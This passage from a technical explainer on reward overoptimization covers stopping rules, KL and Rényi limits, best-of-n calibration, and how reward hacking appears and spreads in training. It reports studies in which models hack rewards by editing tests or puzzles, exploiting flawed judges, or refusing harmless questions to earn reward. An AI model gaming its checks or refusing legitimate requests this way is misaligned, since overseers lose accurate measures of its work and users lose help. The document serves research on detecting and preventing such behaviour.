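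where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\lVert MR\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow, after removing any part of the reward that no policy can affect.

If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below half of its maximum. This happens when a step is more than 60 degrees from the proxy. In the drawing, the first edge gains 0.64 of the maximum and the second gains 0.34, so training stops at the corner between them. If $\theta$ were 45 degrees, the threshold would be 0.71 and training would stop at the first edge.

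This is the condition in the paper's corollary. Under the corollary, training continues at exactly 60 degrees, but a step at that angle cannot lower the true reward even in the worst case. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality, so anyone who copied it literally would stop before the first step. The paper also states the underlying theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but the formula works only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, even a step straight along the proxy could lower the true reward.

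Karwowski and colleagues prove that if training always takes the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. Once one step fails the test, every later step fails too, so the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward on the path. For a training method without this property, the rule might stop training too early, but it would still block every step that could do harm.

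### The price of stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, including grids, a grid with a cliff edge, branching trees, and worlds of 2 to 512 states with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case except 320 in which the algorithm returned no answer because of numerical problems.

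The researchers knew both rewards, so they could give the rule the exact angle. Its perfect record therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how the rule would perform with an estimated angle. The experiments also measure the share of true reward lost by stopping early instead of training to the end. These figures are for one of two training methods, and the other method's figures are similar.

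| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with a penalty for leaving a path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

The losses are large because the true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the cases, so stopping early could only give up gains. The drawing shows why this can happen even when the angle is correct. Stopping at the corner avoids a loss of 0.17 per unit of distance if the true arrow leans right, but gives up a gain of 0.77 per unit if it leans left.

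Even in runs where the true reward did fall, stopping early sometimes did more harm than good. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs. On that line, the average loss from stopping early was 39% for the smallest falls and shrank as the falls got larger, reaching zero where the true reward fell by about a fifth of its full range. The rule therefore helped on average only when the fall was larger than that. Individual runs varied widely around the line, and small falls were much more common than large ones. The researchers recommend the method for cases where avoiding overoptimization is essential.

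The angle is also a weak predictor of where the turning point is. The true reward tended to peak later when the proxy was closer to the true reward, but distance explained only about 12% of the variation in when it peaked. The rule gives a limit below which training is safe, but the turning point may lie far beyond that limit or not exist.

A developer can also be cautious by changing the reward and letting training finish. Karwowski and colleagues derive a penalty that makes the policy maximize the worst true reward within the angle. For language models, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise overestimate. Policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. The developer no longer has to choose a stopping point, but must know that the reward model is pessimistic enough.

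### Where would the angle come from?

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from the amount of data used to learn the proxy, or by comparing the proxy with an expensive evaluation such as expert judgment. The second method requires measuring the true reward, though perhaps only once. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

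They also describe how a developer can continue past the stopping point, by getting a proxy with a smaller angle to the true reward and resuming training. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if the angle eventually shrinks to zero, but the developer would need a valid upper bound on the angle each time.

Language models pose a more basic problem, because a developer cannot estimate the angle between two rewards from the model's own outputs. If each complete answer to a prompt is treated as a single action, a policy's coordinates are the probabilities of all possible answers. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation between the two rewards across those answers, with every answer counting equally. An angle of 30 degrees, for example, is a correlation of 0.87. Nearly all possible answers are strings that the model would never write, so a sample of its outputs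 leaves them out.

Even with a known angle, the rule would probably stop training immediately. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers, all contributing equally to the length of the proxy's arrow, and a training step shifts probability among only 100 of them. The cosine of $\varphi$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{100/10{,}000}=0.1$, so the step is at least 84 degrees from the proxy, and the rule allows it only if $\theta$ is below 6 degrees. A real model has far more possible answers, and a training step noticeably affects a far smaller share of them. Computation is also an obstacle, because the paper's method of finding $MR$ already required too much of it for environments with many states.

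A useful measure for language models must account for which answers the model already tends to give. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It compares two proxies with the same largest overestimate, 0.9, so a limit on the size of the errors would not distinguish them. One proxy overrates answers that are rare at first, and optimizing it raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before the decline. The other overrates an answer that is already common, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start.

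### When does a limit on KL divergence protect?

KL divergence takes account of what the model already writes, so a developer who cannot measure the true reward might set a very small KL budget and hope that it is safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when it is. The paper writes the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and the answer depends on how often the error is extremely large.

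A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under those policies stays close to its initial value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the average true reward does not have to fall below its initial value.

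For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy raises the share of outputs with errors above $t$ to $10/t$, but keeps the initial policy's relative probabilities among those outputs and among the rest. The average error among the outputs above $t$ is $1.5t$, so they add about 15 to the average proxy reward, whatever $t$ is. The last column gives $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, the most that the same KL divergence could add if the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

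| $t$ | Share of outputs above $t$ | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain, heavy tail | Largest possible gain, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 |

When the tail is heavy, no KL budget above zero rules out such policies. When the tail is light, a small budget allows only a small gain from errors. The theorem shows that the harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the second row, the initial policy produces an output with an error above 100,000 only once in $10^{15}$ attempts, so training would be very unlikely to sample one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely move far from the initial policy.

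They also checked the tails of two open reward models. Both models' scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. For random text, one model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the other's were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found nothing extreme. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average proxy reward by only about 0.02. These results are encouraging, but 16,000 samples can't be used to judge much rarer outputs, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

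### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. They state this for all light tails, but it requires tails thinner than exponential, such as those of a normal distribution, because with exponential tails no best policy exists once the penalty is weak enough. Under these conditions there is no turning point to predict.

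Real proxies probably violate the independence condition. In the paper's example, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy's error is zero except on mediocre outputs (true reward between −1 and 1), where it is normal with standard deviation 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward and all the tails are light, but the highest proxy rewards still come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

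If a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, the average true reward rises to about 0.74 when the threshold is near 1, then falls to about 0.31 at a threshold of 3.5. It eventually recovers slowly toward 1, the top of the range in which errors occur, rather than approaching 0 as Kwa and colleagues say. If the errors were independent of true reward, the average would grow without limit. Here it does not, so a proxy can be unbiased and light-tailed and still have a turning point. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true reward also explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found.

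Bounding the reward removes extreme values. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that an output is better than a reference answer, which lies between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding can distort the objective when real outcomes are extreme. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

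Rewards from unit tests are usually bounded already, but an exploit can still become common with only a small increase in KL divergence. A KL limit of 1 nat guarantees a hack rate below 10% only if the exploit originally appeared in fewer than about one in 570,000 outputs.

Limiting Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence can prevent unlimited proxy gains when rewards are heavy-tailed, because Rényi divergence penalizes large increases in an output's probability much more severely. For the policy in the second row of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 16 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.0024. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence works for many heavy-tailed rewards, although its theorem does not cover tails as heavy as $1/t^3$. Limiting the proxy gain still doesn't ensure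 that the true reward rises.

### Calibrating with a sample of true rewards

A developer who can measure the true reward for some outputs before deployment no longer needs a worst-case limit. The formula behind HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing $n$ in best-of-*n*, shows which outputs matter most.

Let $u$ be an output's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and $r(u)$ the average true reward at that percentile. Best-of-*n* selects percentile $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. Differentiating the expected true reward with respect to $n$ and setting the result to zero gives

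$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only when $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$, which is roughly the top $1/n$ of outputs. Increasing $n$ slightly therefore moves probability into that top group from everywhere else. A developer needs true scores for outputs in the top 1% to find out whether $n=100$ is too high, and in the top 0.1% for $n=1{,}000$. Among 200 outputs chosen at random, only about two will be in the top 1%. It is more efficient to score many outputs with the proxy, which is easy to compute, and collect true scores mostly for the highest-scoring ones.

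Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million in all, with true scores from a separate reward model. Most developers could not get nearly that much data from human judges. When the true reward rose and then fell with more optimization, they could find the best setting. When the proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all. They suggest getting true scores from a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute for regular use, but any errors in that substitute carry over to the calibration.

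Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-*n*, which usually selects a high-scoring output but sometimes a lower one, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors high scores. The setting is best when proxy percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the selected outputs. Below that setting, a higher proxy score still goes with a higher true reward on average, and above it the relationship reverses. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. Once $n$ reached about 50, soft best-of-*n* with the best setting earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*.

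Calibration works well here because sampling leaves the policy unchanged. To connect this to training, Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws the number of samples at random. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum, which ideal KL-penalized training would reach. Samples from the initial policy could therefore, in principle, show the turning point of ideal training. But real reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-*n*. Reaching 55 nats by sampling, for example, would take more than $10^{24}$ samples per prompt.

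## Why can small models and short runs give false reassurance?

Developers who cannot calculate a safe stopping point can still test the planned reward by training a small model on it, or by training the intended model for a short time. If reward hacking appears, they can fix the reward before the main run. A test without hacking is much harder to interpret, because hacking may depend on abilities or training time that only the main run has.

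### A fall that weaker agents did not show

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave an early demonstration of the problem. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They then made the agents more capable by using larger networks, finer control over actions, less noisy observations and longer training. They studied network size most closely, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. For four of those five, it fell sharply at a particular network size.

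One of the sharp falls happened in a traffic simulation where cars from a ramp merge onto a busy highway. The policy controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp instead of merging. The highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, then kept their speed, so the average speed rose while people on the ramp stayed stuck.

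An example with made-up numbers shows how extrapolating a trend would have missed this. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. Each car has 2 kilometers to travel, and a car that never merges counts as a 600-second commute.

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Average commute (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest network, merges clumsily | 18 | 111 |
| Small network, merges better | 19 | 105 |
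| Medium network, merges smoothly | 20 | 100 |
| Large network, as the trend predicts | 21 | 95 |
| Large network, stops on the ramp | 20.9 | 116 |

In the last row, 19 cars travel at 22 meters per second and one doesn't move. The average speed is almost exactly what the trend predicts, so a developer watching only this proxy wouldn't notice a problem, but the commute is 21 seconds longer than predicted. The commute prediction is wrong because the trend describes steadily improving merging, and the large network has stopped merging.

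Pan and colleagues collected 23 policies of different sizes for their traffic simulation. Seven had a clearly bad true reward, and the rest had a clearly acceptable one. The researchers then tested three detectors meant to pick out the bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a very small policy that people had checked. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best reached 71.4%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

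Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would not have helped much either, because it was strongly positive in most of the environments even when hacking occurred. The correlation was also higher for policies from the first 1% of training than for fully trained ones, so an early check would have made the proxy look better than it was.

Greater capability was not always harmful. The true reward never fell with four of the nine proxies, and in one version of the Atari game larger agents did better on both the proxy and the true reward. The agents were also small networks trained from scratch, so the study shows that the true reward can fall, but it doesn't measure how common this is in language models.

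### Three explanations for a clean test

| Why no hacking appeared | Further test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the exploit | Tell it about the flaw and ask it to use it, then fine-tune it on examples | It still fails |
| The model could carry it out but never tries | Sample many outputs with a hint about the flaw and many without | It often succeeds with the hint and almost never without |
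| The run ended before the onset | Continue from the last checkpoint | The hack rate rises during the extra steps |

If a model can't carry out an exploit, its clean run is no evidence of how a model that can will behave. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 4B failed to find many types of exploits, and its honest programs often failed on unusual inputs too. Developers can also underestimate a model's ability to hack if they test it only by asking it to. Two larger models showed some ability to use one type of exploit only after fine-tuning on other types.

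Training can't reinforce an exploit that a model never tries, even if the model is capable of it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters that accepted many bad answers when researchers tested it directly, yet the policies they trained against it did not exploit it. Policies did exploit a more accurate judge made from the same model. A run can therefore show no exploitation even when the evaluator is badly flawed, and a policy that tends to produce different outputs might find the flaw at once.

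*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of bad examples can change those habits. In its environment, a model solves an arithmetic puzzle by editing a program, but it can also edit the puzzle or the tests. Only two of eight models learned to hack when the researchers trained them directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including about 190 hacks (roughly 1.2%).

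After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning and reached hack rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B, its hack rate stayed near zero for the whole run, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the hacking. A developer who does a trial run with a model from before such a fine-tuning stage is testing a different initial policy from the one used in the main run.

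### When researchers wanted hacking and did not get it

EleutherAI set out to produce reward hacking to study ways of detecting it. Its researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploits. Each type had its own faulty checker, and a secure checker showed whether a program really worked. The problem descriptions contained clues from which a model could, in principle, work out the flaw.

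The researchers mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which were fairly good at programming and fitted the computing budget. They tried single attempts at each problem, several attempts with feedback, different mixes of exploits, and different training settings. In every case, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because much of it came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checker missed.

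The models did learn to hack when the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers considered this setup too unlike ordinary training to be useful, but the result is evidence against the explanation that the models were incapable of hacking. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploits and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in less than 5%.

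EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one programming problem to another, and switched to GPT-OSS. However, the fine-tuning results come from different sizes of Qwen than the failed runs. The runs may also have been too short, since the gap was still growing slowly and the researchers couldn't afford longer ones.

Other groups have since had no trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack. Deng and colleagues trained versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, both smaller than EleutherAI's, and hacking became the dominant behavior in their runs. Qwen3-8B hacked in Khalifa and colleagues' environment after it saw a few examples. EleutherAI's runs without hacking are therefore evidence only about the models and environment it used, where each of many exploits worked on only a small share of the problems. They do not show that the model family is safe to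 train on a faulty reward.

### How much do clean runs prove?

Some reward hacking starts very late in training. In one run in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 between steps 15,000 and 17,000 while the share of comparisons the model won fell. A 10,000-step trial run would have ended before this happened. Hacking also depends on the training algorithm. In the same experiments, Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear hacking with A2C, an older algorithm, but hacked persistently with GRPO.

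Even for runs of the same length, a handful of clean results rules out very little. If each run of a recipe has a probability $p$ of reaching the onset, then $n$ independent runs all stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Highest chance of hacking in the next run at 95% confidence |
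|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After five clean runs, the chance that the next run hacks could still be 45%. A recipe that hacks in 45% of its runs would produce five clean ones about one time in 20, though this doesn't mean that a 45% rate is likely. For more than about 20 runs, the upper limit calculated this way is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean runs. The calculation assumes that the runs differ only in their random seeds, so five clean runs of a small model set no limit on the hacking rate of a large one.

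Clean short runs also set no limit on the risk in longer runs. If a recipe always reaches its onset at step 300, any number of 200-step runs will be clean. If the risk were the same at every step, doubling the length would raise the limit from 45% to 70%. But the risk is unlikely to be constant, because training keeps changing the policy, and the planted behavior in Prime Intellect's experiments stayed near zero for a long time before it rose sharply.

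Counting outputs instead of runs gives a much tighter limit, but only for the policy that produced those outputs. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of some exploits and tested it on others. For four of the exploit types, about 4,000 attempts at each of three early checkpoints produced no exploits, so by the formula above, the rate at each of those checkpoints was probably below 0.08%. By the last checkpoint, the rate was 44%. This was supervised training on exploits, which pushes a model toward them far more directly than reinforcement learning would.

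### Do larger models hack more?

Published hack rates for models of different sizes don't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, prompts, architecture and tasks. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, draws no general conclusion about size from them. On one benchmark it cites, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of the same size with additional reinforcement learning, used them 13.9% of the time.

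Studies that train several model sizes in one environment are more informative, but their results conflict. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the models that hacked most after fine-tuning had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, had hacking rates below 20%, so testing only those two would have given false reassurance.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that larger models hacked their reward less often, not more. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favored refusing. A much larger model judged which outputs were hacks. The hack rate was 42.6% for the model with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% with 4 billion, 19.1% with 8 billion and 18.3% with 32 billion.

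The difference may depend on how much skill the exploit takes. Any model can refuse a question, so a small one can do it as easily as a large one, and the large one may be better at earning reward in other ways. Rewriting a test so that the program still runs takes some skill. Neither study tests this explanation, and Llama 3.1 8B's resistance in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments shows that size is not the only factor.

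The reward was still unsafe for the larger models, even though they hacked it less often. The 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers after training than before it in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding a check against reference answers to the reward reversed the average effect of training at every model size. Tests on a small model would therefore have correctly shown which reward was better here, but they would have overestimated how much hacking to expect from larger models.

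Small models were less reliable for choosing a training algorithm. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. GRPO's hack rate was between 48% and 53% at every model size tested. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was 67.2% on the smallest model (2 billion parameters) but 45.5% on the largest (8 billion). A developer who compared the two only on the smallest model would have chosen GRPO, even though DAPO hacked less on the largest.

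Countermeasures that often help in small models can also backfire in larger ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to behave more consistently, using models that already had bad habits such as reward hacking. Hacking decreased in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. With 70-billion-parameter models, it decreased in no runs and rose by 23% on average. The paper hypothesizes that larger models hack more coherently, which makes the habit harder to disturb. It included only ten large-model runs for each habit.

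### What carries over between sizes

Some measurements hardly change with model size. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weak judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the weak judge all three stronger judges on a panel rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes.

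A likely reason is that the mistakes come from the judge, which makes them on ordinary answers from a model of any size. The judge might, for example, give full credit for a criterion with two parts when the answer covers only one. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, and it was similar for a much better judge that made about a seventh as many. A developer could probably have measured the weak judge's mistakes on the smallest of the three policies.

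This pattern fits Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly moved the turning point. Deng and colleagues also used runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict onsets in a 4-billion-parameter model. All of these results cover a narrow range of sizes, in settings where the smallest model could already exploit the proxy. They give no reason to expect the same pattern when only the larger model can carry out the exploit.

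### Bringing a late behavior forward

If hacking would appear only in a larger model or a longer run, a developer could try to make it appear sooner. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this for ordinary abilities such as solving mathematics problems. On many tasks, language models do no better than chance until they reach a certain quality, then start to improve. Fine-tuning on the task makes the improvement begin in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it begin in even weaker ones.

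They measure a model's quality by its pretraining loss $L$, which is lower for models that predict text better. Accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = A\max(E - L,\ 0) + B, \qquad E = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $B$ is the accuracy by chance, $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They fine-tune weak models on different amounts of data to find how $E$ moves with $D$, then extrapolate to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. In some cases, this predicted improvement in models that had used up to four times as much computing power.

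Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 3 billion parameters on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning. All three models began hacking earlier with the two higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B's hacking rate had stayed below 20% after the original fine-tuning but now reached about 80% even with the lowest share, so the model had been able to hack all along. The 5% mixture contained fewer hacks than the original data (100 compared with about 190), but they made up a larger share of it.

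A forecaster could extrapolate these onsets back to a share of zero, though Khalifa and colleagues did not attempt this. One obstacle is that fine-tuning may bring forward a different exploit from the one that training would find on its own. Qwen2.5-7B, which was fine-tuned on examples of hacks, almost always tampered with the tests. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, never tampered with the tests and changed the puzzle instead. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause of the difference.

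Snell and colleagues predict what a model can do, but the onset of hacking also depends on what the model tends to do. For example, fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B could find a third of EleutherAI's new exploits but rarely used them unless asked.

In EleutherAI's follow-up study, researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model under test on exploits, had the copy write out its reasoning, and gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model to continue. At the first checkpoint, the original model used exploits in about 0.03% of attempts by itself, but in 18.6% when it continued from 100 words of the copy's reasoning, which shows that it could already use exploits. The researchers estimated its natural hack rate by correcting for how unlikely it was to write those words itself, but early in training the estimate was between a few hundred and 100,000 times too low.

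The researchers found a reason by examining the exploits that the model produced without help. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 exploits did not mention exploiting anything and seemed to arise by accident from ordinary reasoning. Openings that steer a model toward deliberate hacking miss these cases.

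## How does a rare exploit come to dominate a training run?

An exploit that a model first writes by accident can come to dominate a training run in two stages. During discovery, the exploit has to turn up in the policy's own rollouts. During amplification, training rewards the exploit and each update makes it more common, so later batches contain more of it and training reinforces it further.

### Discovery

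Suppose each rollout uses the exploit with probability $p$ and each training step samples $N$ rollouts. On average, $pN$ rollouts per step then use the exploit. If $pN$ is well below 1, the exploit first appears after about $1/(pN)$ steps.

The actual wait varies widely around this average. With 128 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 780 steps to appear on average, but the middle 95% of runs would find it between step 20 and step 2,900, even if its probability never changed.

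The exploit must also score higher than other rollouts for the same prompt, because the model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this delays ordinary learning too. A model can fail a hard mathematics problem in every rollout for many steps, learn almost nothing from it, and then suddenly start solving it.

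They also show how much depends on chance. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model twice from the same checkpoint, and the two runs differed only in the random sampling of rollouts. Of 134 very hard test problems that the model had failed at the checkpoint, one run learned to solve 12 on average and the other 8.3.

### Amplification

The odds of an exploit are its hack rate $h$ divided by $1-h$. If each step multiplies the odds by the same factor, their logarithm grows in a straight line:

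$$\log\frac{h_t}{1-h_t}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+rt$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate per step and $p$ is the hack rate at the start. Setting $h_t$ to one half gives the time until the exploit appears in half of all rollouts:

$$t_{50}=\frac{1}{r}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Suppose an exploit starts at 0.16% and its odds grow by 25% per step, so that $r$ is about 0.22. The hack rate is 1.4% after 10 steps, 12% after 20, 56% after 30 and 92% after 40. The growth rate is constant, but someone watching the hack rate would see little change in the first ten steps and then a rapid rise.

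*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives a general version of this rule. In its model of training, the log of the ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their scores, minus a term for any bonus that encourages varied outputs. Without such a bonus, the log ratio follows a straight line when the difference in scores is constant. The bonus pushes the two probabilities toward equality, so it would help a rare exploit at first and hold it back once it was common.

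The difference in scores may not stay constant, though. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO with a perfect checker and two kinds of output, one always rewarded and the other never. They have correct answers in mind, but the mathematics is the same if the rewarded output is an exploit. Their equation can be rewritten as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h}=\eta\sqrt{h(1-h)}$$

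where $\eta$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A rare exploit gets a large advantage whenever it appears, but it appears so seldom that the total push is weaker. At a hack rate of 1%, the log-odds grow only a fifth as fast as at 50%. An exploit with a probability of exactly zero never grows.

Legitimate learning can also produce a long plateau followed by a jump, so that shape alone is not a sign of hacking. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports it in models from two families learning programming tasks. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives it for models learning to solve increasingly long problems. Until a model can solve the longer problems reliably, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it little.

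### A test with planted words

Prime Intellect's experiments of May 2026 offer a rare chance to check these formulas, because the company planted the exploit and knew how common it was before training. It trained Llama 3.2 1B for 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step. The total reward was

$$(1-w)\times\text{visible reward}+w\times\text{hidden reward}$$

where the visible reward measured performance on the stated writing task, the hidden reward was 1 if the output contained the planted word and 0 otherwise, and $w$ was the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. This is a company's unreviewed work on an artificial exploit, reported with a single takeover time for each word.

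In the rarity experiments, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different planted word in each run. The table compares the observed takeover times with two predictions, both calculated for this report from Prime Intellect's figures. Each prediction uses the run for "forgotten" to set its one unknown constant.

| Word | Initial rate | Expected uses per batch | Observed steps to 50% | Prediction with constant growth | Prediction with slower growth while rare |
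|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – | – |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 11 (fitted) | 11 (fitted) |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 24 | 51 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 26 | 62 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | 29 | 88 |

The constant-growth formula, with $r$ at about 0.22 per step, predicts the right timing for "midnight" but is much too early for the three rarer words. The errors begin where a batch is expected to contain fewer than one use of the word. Prime Intellect likewise attributes the delay at low rates to an early search phase.

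Prime Intellect's separate experiments, which used different prompts and "silver" as the planted word, give some further support for the growth rate. The rapid rise in those experiments took roughly 20 steps, and at 0.22 per step, going from 1% to 50% takes 20 or 21. Otherwise, the constant-growth formula has passed only one test, on "midnight".

Waiting for the first use cannot explain the whole delay. By the $1/(pN)$ rule, "ocean" should first have appeared after about 2 steps, "copper" after 3 and "Tuesday" after 5. But "ocean" and "copper" took over roughly 20 steps later than predicted, and "Tuesday" more than 70 steps later.

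Another explanation, from the growth equation of Rad and colleagues, is that a rare word's frequency grows slowly even after the policy has found it. This equation's predictions are closer for the three rarest words, but its prediction for "midnight" is 9 steps too late, and neither formula fits the whole table.

The initial rates are also uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on 640 outputs, or five batches. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate between 0.004% and 0.87%. At the lowest of these rates, a word would take about 200 steps just to appear once. An overestimated rate could therefore explain one late takeover, but it is less likely to explain why all three rare words took over late.

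Besides rarity, the words differed in how closely they related to forests, which Prime Intellect deliberately varied from closely related to unrelated. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in a copper key. To use "Tuesday", the model shifted to a different kind of story, and the rates of nine other tracked words changed by more than 5 percentage points. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly partly because the model had to change more of its writing.

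Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to be amplified, but the rarest word it tested appeared about once in 640 outputs, and much rarer exploits could behave differently.

### Why one find may not be enough

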